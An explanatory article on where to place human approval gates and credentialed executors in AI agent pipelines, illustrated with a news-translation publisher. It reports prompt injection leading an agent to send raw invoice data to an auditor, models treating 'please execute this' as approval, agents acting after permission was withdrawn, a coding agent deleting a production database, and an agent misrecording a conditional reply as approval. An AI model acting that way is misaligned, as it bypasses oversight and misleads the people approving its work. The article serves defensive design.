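# Where to put human approval in a pipeline of AI agents: central review, distributed execution

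## How an agent pipeline works and what can be centralised in it

A pipeline of AI agents is a series of software steps in which language models perform most of the tasks and pass their results along until something leaves the organisation, such as an article or a payment, or a change enters its code. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It reads the information it has, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds such models, finds that most systems in real use include points where a person can inspect a proposed action and approve or reject it.

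An organisation that wants a human approval point has to decide where the person reviews the work and which software carries out the decision afterwards. This involves three separate choices, rather than one choice between a centralised system and a distributed one. The path of a single news brief shows where each comes up.

### One brief, from source text to publication

A publisher might use an agent pipeline to turn foreign news into short briefs in English. When a report in Portuguese arrives about a strike at the port of Santos, it goes to the orchestrator, the component, often itself an agent, that divides a task, assigns the parts and collects the results. The orchestrator passes the report to a worker, an agent that does one part of the task, with instructions to write 150 words in English. Another worker checks each name and figure in the draft against the source, while a third writes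 the newsletter line and the social media post. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its research system in the same way, with a lead agent that delegates to specialised agents working in parallel.

These steps are tidier than newsroom practice. *‘It’s like talking about how I use a pencil’* (Nurminen and Havumetsä, 2026), a study of Finnish journalists, summarises earlier research on how journalists translate. They start with the content and goals of the story, and some choices at that stage are socially significant, such as which people from the source country get a voice in the new version. Translation, checking and editing, and publication follow. In a pipeline, the orchestrator's instructions and the worker's draft settle much of this before an editor sees anything. If the draft leaves out the port authority's reply to the strikers, the English text will still read well, and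 the editor will find the omission only by checking the source.

So far nothing has left the publisher. To publish, an agent makes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as "publish to website" and the wording of the brief. The model only writes this request. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, reads it and has the tool run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which a tool call takes the tool's name and an input and returns a string of text. Because the request and its execution are separate, software can stop between them and wait for a person.

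Running the tool usually requires a credential, meaning a password or key. For the website, the credential is the publishing key of the content management system, the software in which the newsroom stores its pages. The executor is the component that holds the credential for an action and performs the action. It can be part of the agent's harness or a small separate program with no language model.

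The approval gate comes before the executor and blocks an action until a recorded decision allows it. Here the reviewer is the editor, who reads the brief beside the Portuguese source and approves, edits or rejects it. The software then stores an approval record showing who approved which version of what, on what evidence and under which policy. Once this record exists, the executor sends the brief to the website, the newsletter, the app and social media. Publishing is an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can cleanly undo its outside effects. The publisher can correct the web page an hour later, but the newsletter will already be in people's inboxes.

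This publisher's agents produce 12 briefs an hour. One editor reviews them all at four minutes each, which takes 48 minutes of every hour. Each approved brief goes out through four channels, so one decision by the editor covers four publishing actions. The pipeline performs 48 of these actions an hour (the match with the 48 minutes is a coincidence). If the editor had to approve each action separately, they would get 48 requests an hour instead of 12, many of them about a text they had already read.

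The example is invented, but small newsrooms work roughly like this. Enlace Latino NC translates its Spanish-language reporting into English with OpenAI's tools, and its bilingual editors review every translation before publication.

### Coordination, review and execution

In central coordination, one component hands out the work and collects the results. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes this as a hub with spokes and contrasts it with a decentralised mesh, in which agents communicate directly with one another. It also describes hybrids that combine an orchestrator with direct contact between workers. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) includes an arrangement with no coordinator, in which agents read from and write to a common store and act on what they find there.

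Central review means that every proposed action waits in the same review queue, whichever agent proposed it. Central execution means that one component holds the credentials for all the channels and performs every action.

A publisher can have any one of these without the other two. For example, only coordination is central when an orchestrator assigns incoming reports to a Portuguese desk and a Korean desk, and each desk approves and publishes its own briefs. If the translation workers instead take reports from a shared folder, with no orchestrator, and send all their drafts to one editor, only review is central, as long as each worker publishes its own approved briefs.

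Existing software supports these separations. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that in its toolkit for building agents, when an agent several levels down calls a tool that needs approval, the request appears on the outer run, the one the application started. A person can therefore see all the requests together, even though the tools belong to different agents.

Execution can also be centralised on its own. In Anthropic's hosted service, some credentials sit in a vault that the agents cannot reach. An agent sends its tool call to a proxy, a program between the agent and the outside service. The proxy fetches the credential and makes the call. Separate agents with no common orchestrator could all publish through such a proxy, whether one editor, ten editors or nobody reviews their work.

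### Four layouts

Three independent choices give eight combinations, and real systems add more by mixing them. Four layouts are enough to show the differences that matter for approval.

| Layout | Coordination | Review | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One orchestrator | The orchestrator requests each decision from a person | The orchestrator |
| B | With or without an orchestrator | One queue for all proposed actions | Several executors, for example one per channel |
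| C | With or without an orchestrator | Each worker has its own reviewer | Each worker has its own executor |
| D | With or without an orchestrator | An automated reviewer, with exceptions going to a person | One executor or several |

A developer who follows the approval procedure in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* with a single orchestrating agent gets Layout A. The developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns a list of pending calls with a saved state. The application marks each call as approved or rejected based on the person's decision, and the same run resumes from the saved state and executes the approved calls. If the editor is away, the application can store the state and resume later. The list can hold several calls, so an application could show the Santos brief once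 and apply the editor's answer to all four channels.

Layout A is attractive because there is very little to build, since one program holds the task, the request, the answer and the means to act on it. Anthropic started its own hosted service in a similar way, with all the components in one container, and says one benefit was having no boundaries between services to design. The drawback is that the orchestrator becomes a single point of failure, so the whole pipeline stops if it fails.

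Layout A also raises the question of whether the same agent should obtain an approval and carry out the action. A person still makes the decision, so the agent is not approving its own work. The question is which software component asks for the decision, which one records it and which one acts on it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why this question hardly arose before agents. A programmer who approved a change on GitHub, a site where teams store and review code, typically also held the login session that authorised it, so approval and execution came from the same person. With agents, the editor may approve in one window while another process holds the publishing key, and whether that process can publish without the approval depends on how the engineers built it.

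In layout B the editor has one list, and several executors act on it. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites and applications, describes a small version for expense claims. Each claim runs as its own workflow, which checks the amount, reports that it is waiting and pauses. A single agent keeps the list of waiting claims. When a manager approves one, the agent passes the approval, with the manager's name and the time, to the right workflow, which then processes the claim. The wait can last for months without keeping an agent running. If nobody answers within the time limit, seven days in the example, the workflow stops with an error. Engineers call this failing closed, which means the system blocks the action when the approval is missing or the check is down.

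For the news publisher, layout B would mean one queue for the editor and four executors, each with the credential for one channel. People like it because the editor works through a single list while each channel's team keeps control of its own keys and software. The publisher's engineers would have to add a step that lets one decision release four actions. Cloudflare's example does not need this step. Layout B also does not settle the same-agent question, since in the expense example the same workflow waits for approval and then acts.

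Layout C gives each worker its own reviewer and its own executor. This lets someone who knows the language or subject review the work, and it keeps a backlog at one desk from holding up the others. Large news organisations come close to this layout in how they review work. Ramachandran writes in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists* that more than 100 Reuters translators, working in seven languages, use an AI tool that improves machine translations. Journalists edit and verify the output before it reaches readers, and they answer for the result. Ramachandran is Reuters' chief technology officer, so this is the company's own account, and it does not describe which software publishes the translations.

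In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics, the BBC's head of responsible AI says that thousands of staff make editorial decisions every day, mostly by themselves, and turn to a central team when they need support. He wants to extend that model to AI. A desk can also have more than one reviewer. Columbia Journalism Review reports that at a Cleveland newsroom where AI drafts articles from reporters' material, both an editor and the reporters who supplied the material check the result. A publisher with one editor can't spread review across people in these ways. Even if it had separate worker agents for Portuguese, Korean and Spanish, the same person would review all their output, so there would still be a single queue.

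Layout D puts an automated reviewer, a model or rule that decides in place of a person, at the gate and sends people only the exceptions. It attracts publishers because output can grow without review time growing to match, whereas in the other three layouts every additional brief adds four minutes of review. Almost all the newsrooms in the Reuters Institute's interviews still regard human oversight as the main safeguard for AI-generated content, but several interviewees already describe the strain of reviewing it. The Indian news site Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted output it expects its staff to review because the close reading was tiring them.

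The rule determines what counts as an exception. Under OpenAI's guidance for authorised cybersecurity work, a separate reviewer or policy component examines the exact action that the agent proposes. The system denies anything outside the agreed scope and pauses ambiguous or high-risk actions until a person approves them. Bindschaedler and colleagues give an example closer to publishing, a rule that lets a translated segment skip human review only if it is short, passes checks on glossary and structure, and comes from a source in a subject area that the policy declared low-risk in advance. Such a rule can seem cautious and still be a poor substitute for an editor. When they replayed it on past Wikipedia translations, they found that people had edited most of the additional segments it would have let through.

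An automated reviewer can be added to any of the other layouts, because it changes who decides at the gate without moving the gate. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' proposed design, the executor runs the same check on the approval record whether the decision came from a person, a rule or the valid reuse of an earlier decision. The publisher of briefs could therefore start by having the editor read every brief and later let a rule decide on some of them, without moving the queue or the publishing keys.

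## Choosing which actions wait for a person

After reviewing 12 briefs, the publisher's editor has 12 minutes left in the hour. The agents also look up sources, save drafts, change the glossary and correct live pages. If all of these actions waited for approval too, the editor would fall behind or start approving without reading. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, while sending none leaves the agents without limits. The publisher therefore has to choose which actions need approval.

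### Sorting the actions

The publisher's engineers can start by listing each tool an agent can call and each credential an executor holds, along with what using it could change. They need to consider inputs as well as tool names, because one tool can do very different things depending on its inputs. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, assigns a risk tier to the whole call, including its inputs. Sending an email is riskier than saving it as a draft, and a bulk deletion without a filter is riskier than one with a filter. These tiers are research labels, not an industry standard. Some tools come with risk labels from their developers, but Younesi advises checking these against a local policy because they may not be trustworthy.

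Next comes the classification. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, classify actions by reversibility (can anyone undo it?) and impact (how much damage would a mistake do?). Impact is hard to judge in one go. It helps to ask separately how bad the harm could be, how many people or records the action affects, and whether anyone outside the organisation can see the result. For the publisher, the answers might look like this:

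| Action | Can the publisher undo it? | Possible harm | Reach | Visible outside? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public news page | Nothing to undo | Very small | None | Barely | Runs freely |
| Save a draft | Yes | Small | One brief | No | Runs freely |
| Change a glossary entry | Yes | Moderate | Every later brief that uses the word | Not at first | Runs with notice |
| Publish a brief | No | Large | All readers | Yes | Waits |
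| Delete archive pages | Only from a backup | Large | Up to the whole archive | Yes | Waits, or never runs |

The worst answer in a row should count for more than the average. An editor can reverse a glossary change in seconds, but until someone notices it, a wrong entry for *greve*, the Portuguese word for a strike, would go into every brief about the port of Santos. A notice works for a glossary change because the editor can still fix the entry after reading it, but it is much less useful when the newsletter has already gone out with a mistake.

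AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has the same three treatments. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions need approval. Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also has three tiers, and lets the user set the thresholds or the system learn them. One risk of learned thresholds is that a system that learns from a tired editor's approvals will ask less often.

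AWS's security guidance has no notice tier. It lets agents read without approval, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and sets stricter approval for payments, deletions and external communications, which can mean several reviewers. The glossary change would therefore wait for the editor. This stricter rule makes sense against an attacker, who could do the damage before anyone reads a notice. For ordinary mistakes, it seems too strict for a publisher with one editor, who would have to review changes that take seconds to reverse. Publishing a brief needs approval under both schemes.

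Software then has to apply these decisions, and the order of the rules matters. Huang and Zhou put deny rules first, and these block an action even if another rule permits it. Allow rules come next and let low-risk actions through. Everything else goes to a person. The publisher could deny the release of any brief under embargo and allow reading and saving drafts. If an engineer later adds a tool that texts subscribers and nobody classifies it, its calls match no rule and go to the editor, which is safer than letting them run unreviewed. The order also limits the damage from a careless allow rule. If a rule let the social media worker post freely, the deny rule would still stop it from releasing an embargoed brief.

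Huang and Zhou note that the classification can be so coarse that safe actions get stuck, or so fine that it becomes a burden to maintain. AWS adds that a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the agent should not have the final say on the tier, because a web page could contain hidden text describing the agent's next action as a routine correction. Fixed rules should set the tier, though a model can suggest one for the rules to check. The rules can also take circumstances into account. Saving a draft is harmless, but an agent that saves 300 in a minute has probably gone wrong, and the software could stop it and ask a person.

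### Plans, single actions, batches and finished products

Once the publisher has decided that publishing must wait for an editor's approval, it still has to decide whether the editor approves the plan for a brief, one action, several actions together or the finished text.

A request to approve a single action states exactly what will happen next but usually omits how the agent got there. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request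 has no reason to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
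| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, joined into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. The further gain from the consequence statement is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, the statement gave no advantage over the log, and people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each. Real reviewers may also do worse than these volunteers, because harmful requests rarely make up half of a real queue.

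The same drift can happen in a news brief without any attacker. One worker shortens a union's claim about unpaid wages, another cuts "the union said" to save space, and a third turns the sentence into the headline. Each edit looks reasonable, but the headline now presents the claim as a fact.

Plan approval is a good time to correct a misunderstanding because the agent hasn't done the work yet. But the reviewer can't see how the agent will carry out the plan. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of eight people supervising agents, in which the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action listed and the action performed. In one travel booking, the list showed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. An editor who approves a plan to include the port authority's reply still doesn't know whether the reply is in the brief.

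In a batch, a person approves or rejects several actions with one decision. This works well for the publisher's four channels, which all carry the same text. It works badly for 20 unrelated briefs, because one click would release the brief that needed attention along with the 19 sound ones. Actions belong in a batch if the same facts determine whether all of them should go ahead.

An editor who reviews the finished product sees what readers will see, including the combined effect of small edits. The wage headline would be easier to catch at this stage, especially with the source alongside. But the editor finds any problem late. Seven of the eight people in Zhou, Roy and colleagues' study disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, they typically retraced the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first error, explained the correction and waited for the agent to redo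 the rest.

The study turns this pattern into a model that places checks to minimise the user's expected time. The chance that every step in a run is correct is the product of the chances for each step, so ten steps that are each 95% reliable all come out right only about 60% of the time. With fewer checks, the user is interrupted less often but takes longer to find an error and has more work to redo. In one example, five steps have success rates between 70% and 90%, and confirming, inspecting and redoing a step take equal time. Once the user has verified step 1, the model places the remaining checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

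In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, checks placed by the model cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model assumes that outputs are clearly right or wrong and that early errors spread to later steps. It counts only time, not the harm from a published mistake, so a publisher can't use it to decide whether publication should wait, but it is more useful for deciding whether to add an earlier check. For a 150-word brief, checking the finished text once against the source is probably enough. For a long investigation, where a wrong figure could spread through several sections, an editor would save time by checking the facts before the agents write the rest.

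### What current products ask people to approve

Most products request approval for individual actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins up to April 2026. Fifteen of the products pause for approval while the agent is running. Typical requests are for a shell command in Claude Code, a terminal command in Manus or a call to an outside service in ChatGPT Actions.

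Other units of approval are less common. Devin, a coding agent, asks a person to approve its plan and later the finished code change. Claude Code shows file edits as a comparison of old and new text. Gemini CLI and Codex ask for approval when an agent needs wider permissions than it has. IsolateGPT, a research system, bundles related actions into one request but keeps each one visible.

The most common approval requests often give people the least information. According to Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of Manus ask for permission with almost no context, and many other products show only the raw command. Plans and text comparisons give a reviewer far more information, but they accompany less common kinds of request.

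The most common way products reduce the number of approval requests is an "always allow" button. Each click permanently widens what the agent may do, and Wang and colleagues found only two products with any support for narrowing it again. AWS recommends limiting standing approvals to a specific command, form of input or resource, and making them easy to revoke. It advises against approving all future operations of a type. If the editor clicked "always allow" on the publishing tool, the agent could publish without further approval.

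Another method is to let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, and require approval only for actions that reach outside it. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that this cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. The method suits programming, where much of the work can stay inside the sandbox. A publisher would gain less, because every brief eventually has to leave the sandbox and the editor would still have 12 decisions to make an hour.

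Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the agents tended towards two extremes. Some asked for approval very often, while others relied on automatic review that users could hardly see or control. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set permissions for the browser.

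The spread of human approval across products shows that companies find approval requests practical to ship. Wang and colleagues read too much into it when they treat it as large-scale evidence that human approval is more reliable than automated judgment, since their own survey describes users who click through requests out of fatigue. Whether a particular gate is worth having depends on what the reviewer catches and how much harm a mistake would do.

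### When a gate pays for itself

A gate saves money on average when:

chance of error × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review + cost of delay

Suppose 2% of briefs contain a serious error, each such error costs the publisher $500 on average, and an editor spends four minutes reviewing each brief, at a cost of $4. Without review, errors cost an average of $10 per brief. An editor who catches 60% of them saves $6 per brief, so review is worthwhile as long as delay costs less than $2 per brief. A long queue can push the cost of delay above that. If the editor catches only 15%, review saves $1.50 and the publisher loses $2.50 per brief, before counting delay. The editor has to catch 40% of the errors to cover the cost of the editing time.

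Measured catch rates depend heavily on the task and on what reviewers see. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests when shown the shortest description and 76% when shown the consequence statement. If the expected loss is $10 per item, review would save $4.50 per item at the first rate and about $7.60 at the second, so changing what the screen shows could make a barely worthwhile approval step clearly worthwhile.

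The same calculation explains the tiers. If a wrongly saved draft costs $1 to sort out and 2% of saves go wrong, even a perfect reviewer would prevent an average loss of only two cents per draft. If the four channels were approved separately, with the first approval taking $4 of time and each of the other three taking $1, review would cost $7 to save roughly the same $6.

Reviewers also stop good work, which the formula leaves out. The volunteers who saw the consequence statement refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests. If the publisher's editor sent back 10% of sound briefs, at $20 each in rework and lost time, review would cost an extra $1.96 per brief, nearly all of the $2 gain.

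A bigger problem is that an average loss can hide a rare catastrophe. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost $50 each and the remaining one, a libel, costs $450,000. The average is still about $500. The publisher makes an error roughly once every four hours, so at 40 hours a week it would take about two years to reach 1,000 errors. For all that time, the accounts might show only $50 mistakes. On that evidence, an editor who catches 60% of errors appears to save 60 cents per brief for $4 of work, and a manager could reasonably conclude, before any libel had occurred, that the gate wastes money.

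The catch rate can mislead in the same way. An editor who finds 60% of all errors but never recognises a libel prevents very little of the expected loss. For rare and severe errors, the publisher should ask what share of the loss its reviewers prevent, and whether it could survive the loss. A company with $200,000 in reserves can't treat a $450,000 judgment as an average of $9 a brief. Huang and Zhou apply similar reasoning to emergency departments. Sending a critical patient to the waiting room is far worse than treating a mild case too urgently, so they bias the check towards the safer mistake. They also recommend fixed limits on what agents can do, such as caps on spending or on the number of calls, because a series of actions that each look safe can do serious damage together.

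Some gates exist to make a person accountable for the decision. In Huang and Zhou's example of bank lending, the agent only recommends, a credit officer decides and the system keeps a log for regulators. If a law or contract requires a named person's approval, the organisation has to keep the gate even if the reviewer catches too few errors to cover the cost. It should record this reason, because colleagues may otherwise assume that the gate catches mistakes and remove checks elsewhere.

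### Signs that a gate is in the wrong place

A rejection that changes nothing is one sign that approval comes too late. For example, the editor rejects a brief and then learns that the newsletter software sent it when the worker saved the final draft. The publisher can look for such cases by comparing the time of each decision with the time of the first effect outside the organisation. That effect may come earlier than people expect. If a worker sends a confidential document to an outside translation service, a gate before publication is too late to prevent the disclosure. Zhou and colleagues' review of agent software lists checking after execution as a possible form of oversight, but this protects the publisher only if it can still reverse the action.

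Harmless actions that pile up in the queue are another sign. Wang and colleagues describe how a single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval requests. In the publisher's records, this type of action would have hundreds of approvals, no rejections and decisions made within a second or two. That pattern could mean the action is safe or that the editor has stopped reading. A second person can check a sample of the approved items before anyone moves the action to a lower tier.

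A dangerous action that runs freely under a harmless label never enters the approval queue, so the queue's records won't show it. The publisher might let its correction tool run without approval because it is meant to fix spelling, but the same tool could change "$3 million" to "$30 million" on a live page. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues trace to settings that let the agent write to live systems during a development task. To find such cases, the publisher has to sample the actions that ran without approval and check what each one changed. It should also reclassify a tool whenever the tool gains a new input or permission.

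## Separating the approval from the execution

Once the editor approves the Santos brief, software has to publish it. The orchestrator that asked for the approval could do this with its own publishing key. Alternatively, the publisher could give the key to a separate executor, which reads the approval record and publishes only what the record covers. The editor does the same four minutes of work either way, but different things can go wrong afterwards.

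### The case for one agent doing both

The agent that asked for the approval already has the source, the draft and the editor's comments. If the website rejects the page because the headline is too long, this agent can shorten the headline and try again within seconds. A small executor with no language model can only report the error and wait for someone to fix it.

A single agent also needs no handover. With a separate executor, engineers have to agree on a format for the approval record and decide what happens when the executor is down. The first of the eight security design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is to keep the protection mechanism as small and simple as possible. They reasoned that normal use doesn't reveal flaws that allow unwanted access, so someone has to find them by inspection, and a small design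 is easier to inspect.

Keeping records is also simpler when one agent does everything and writes its own log, because it can't lose records to simultaneous writes by different processes. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a system that splits planning, approval, execution and auditing between components with a shared log. When two processes wrote to the log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning. With eight, 31.32% did.

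For local work that is easy to undo, these advantages are usually enough. If an agent asks to rename 40 drafts and then renames them wrongly, the editor can change the names back. Bindschaedler and colleagues intend their guarded-commit design only for actions with irreversible effects outside the organisation.

Using one agent may also be safer than it sounds. In a toolkit like OpenAI's, ordinary code holds the request until someone approves it, so the publisher doesn't have to trust the model to wait.

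But an agent that can shorten an approved headline can also change its meaning. If it cuts the words "union says" to fit the page template, readers get a headline that no editor has seen.

### What can go wrong when the agent holds the key

An agent with the publishing key can publish without approval. Some developers rely on an instruction in the prompt to prevent this. Jing tested this approach by telling three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then having each model judge 150 cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model permitted all of them because it treated the words "please execute this" in the request as the approval. The models often changed their answer when they judged the same case again.

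These models were judging written cases that Jing compiled, so the 78.1% doesn't measure how often a publisher's own agents would publish without asking. It does show that telling an agent to wait for approval is a poor substitute for blocking it from publishing until someone approves.

An agent can also misreport the decision. Suppose the editor replies, "Fine once the union confirms the figure," and the agent records this as an approval. If the same agent then publishes the brief based on its own record, nothing in the pipeline checks that record against the editor's reply. This can happen through an ordinary misreading, without malice, and the log will still list the brief as approved by the editor.

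The remaining danger is that the agent acts on something other than what the person approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 published security flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products already in use. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent then did, even though nothing had changed in the meantime. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts behind it had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script.

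Pausing the harness only partly solves this. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain and OpenHands, two widely used frameworks for building agents, run an approved call without rechecking that the approval still stands. If the editor approved a brief at 10:00 for the 11:00 newsletter and withdrew the approval at 10:30, such a pipeline could still send it.

More capable models help only if they reliably receive notice that permission has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which the permission could change while they worked, and stated the rule about permission in the prompt. When a notice of the change arrived in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. When no notice arrived, all five usually went ahead, even if they had a tool that would have shown them the change. A check at the moment of action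 doesn't depend on the model receiving a notice.

In another of his tests, agents fixed bugs in software and then tried to release the fixed code after someone had withdrawn permission. When the release service checked only that the code was unchanged, all 12 unauthorised releases went through. When it also checked the permission, it blocked all 12. In 11 of those 12 cases, the agents then released the code to a test environment, which their instructions allowed. So a refusal need not stop the work if the instructions give the agent a permitted alternative.

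### Two keys and a confused compiler

Accountants dealt with this problem before computers existed through separation of duties, which means that the clerk who requests a payment can't also approve it. A thief then needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake goes through only if two people miss it.

Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computer security as "separation of privilege", crediting Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance in 1973. Using the example of a bank safe-deposit box, they explain that a lock with two keys is stronger than a lock with one because different people or programs can hold the keys. They write that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the protection once the keys are separated. For the news publisher, the two keys are the editor's approval record and the executor's publishing credential, and neither should be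 enough to publish a brief alone.

Two of their other principles also apply. The first is that a system should refuse access unless something explicitly permits it, which is the same idea as failing closed. The second is that software should check every access, and that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering an earlier check. The frameworks that run an approved call without looking at the approval again rely on a remembered check. Saltzer and Schroeder's term for an approval gate is "prescript", which their glossary defines as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, creating an opportunity for human judgment.

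In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney argued that businesses needed a different kind of computer security from the military. Companies worry more about fraud and error in their records than about leaked secrets, which are the military's main concern. Clark and Wilson proposed that people change important data only through approved programs, and that different people carry out the different steps of a transaction. In a purchase, for instance, one person places the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a meeting of security specialists held that October in response to the paper.

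Nash and Poland examined a widely used commercial product that protected financial transactions. Its policy was sensible and included separation of duties, yet it broke Clark and Wilson's rules. They also describe dynamic separation, in which what people may do depends on what they have already done. For example, a publisher with two editors could let either one write or approve text, as long as neither approves their own. An organisation can therefore get the benefit of separation without assigning people to permanent roles or following one formal model.

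Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at a company that sold computing time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

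Every part of the system had done what its programmers intended. The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to supply a token for the billing file, and didn't have one.

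An agent with a publishing key can become such a deputy, because it reads text from outsiders and acts with the publisher's authority. Moving the key to an executor doesn't by itself remove the risk, because the executor then becomes the privileged program. Suppose the executor holds a key for the whole website and a worker tells it which page to write to. If the approval record covers only the text, a worker with the wrong address could overwrite last week's election result with the approved Santos brief. The record therefore has to name the page and the channel as well as the text. It then works much like one of Hardy's capabilities, because it permits only one particular action.

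Recent agent designs vary in how strictly they apply the principle. *Parallax* (2026) is the strictest, requiring that the system that reasons be unable to act and the system that acts be unable to reason. The agent can only propose actions, and a separate process validates each one. For the publisher, even saving a draft would go through that process, which seems excessive for something an editor can undo. In *L3M* (2026), one agent can build a program but not run it, another can run it but not change it, and the approval between them specifies the program's exact bytes. This is closer to what the publisher needs, with publishing in place of running.

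### How a guarded commit works

Bindschaedler and colleagues work out the separation in the most detail. Their design keeps approvals in a ledger, a log that software can add to but can't alter. They distinguish this from an ordinary activity log, where an entry shows that Alice approved something but not which text she approved or which rules applied. An executor can't use such an entry to decide whether a particular publication may go ahead.

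The Santos brief would go through the design like this:

1. **Proposal.** The orchestrator proposes to publish the brief. A separate component, the transaction manager, gives the proposal a number and notes which version of the publishing policy is in force and what the ledger contains at that moment. Another component checks that every route through the plan to publication passes the required approval gate.
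2. **Frozen evidence.** The software saves the material that the policy says the editor must see, such as the draft, the Portuguese source and the results of the fact check. Later changes to any of these don't affect the saved copy.
3. **Human decision.** The editor reads the saved material and approves, edits or rejects the brief.
4. **Record.** The software adds the approval record to the ledger. The record includes a hash of the approved text, a short code that a program calculates from the text and that changes if even one character changes.
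5. **Check.** The executor compares the record with the brief it has received and with the steps that the pipeline actually took.
6. **Action.** If everything matches, the executor uses its publishing key. If anything doesn't, it blocks the brief.

The check in the fifth step has four conditions, and the brief has to meet all of them.

| Condition | What the executor needs to establish | How the Santos brief could fail |
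|---|---|---|
| A gate on the path taken | The steps that ran include the kind of approval required for that route | The brief took the route for legal risks but has only an ordinary editorial approval |
| The same policy version | The decision used the policy and ledger state fixed at the start | The editor's decision belongs to an older policy that required no source check |
| The identical artefact | The text has the same hash as the approved text | A worker changed the headline after approval |
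| Valid reuse or automation | Any earlier decision or automatic rule really covers this case | The software reused an approval that the editor gave for a different report |

The software that runs the workflow produces the account of which steps ran, or the checking component reconstructs it from signed records of each step. The language model never supplies this account, because an agent that had skipped the editor could report that it hadn't.

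The fourth condition matters when no person has made a fresh decision. Before reusing an earlier decision, the software must confirm that the policy is the same, the material matches exactly after minor normalisation, and the earlier reviewer is still qualified to decide. It then writes a new record that points back to the original decision. A reused decision can't itself be reused, so each reuse rests directly on a human decision. An automatic rule needs a written scope, including which failures its checks don't cover.

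For translations, Bindschaedler and colleagues match cases by the source passage, the language pair and the policy version. But a language model can translate the same Portuguese sentence differently on two days, so approval of one translation doesn't make a later one correct. A publisher could include the English text in the comparison, but it would then reuse fewer approvals.

These checks are useless if the agent can publish without going through the executor. The design therefore depends on credential confinement, which means that only the executor has the publishing key. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest three ways to achieve this, which a publisher can combine. The publisher can issue short-lived keys that each work for only one approved action. It can block the agents' network access to the publishing system, so that their requests have to pass through a program that checks the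 record. Or it can run the agents in a sandbox where they can ask for the action but can't read the key.

### A brief that changes after approval

Suppose the editor approves the Santos brief at 10:06. The brief opens with "Dockworkers at the port of Santos went on strike on Monday over what their union says are two months of unpaid wages." The approval record contains a hash of the whole brief, for example one beginning with 8c41.

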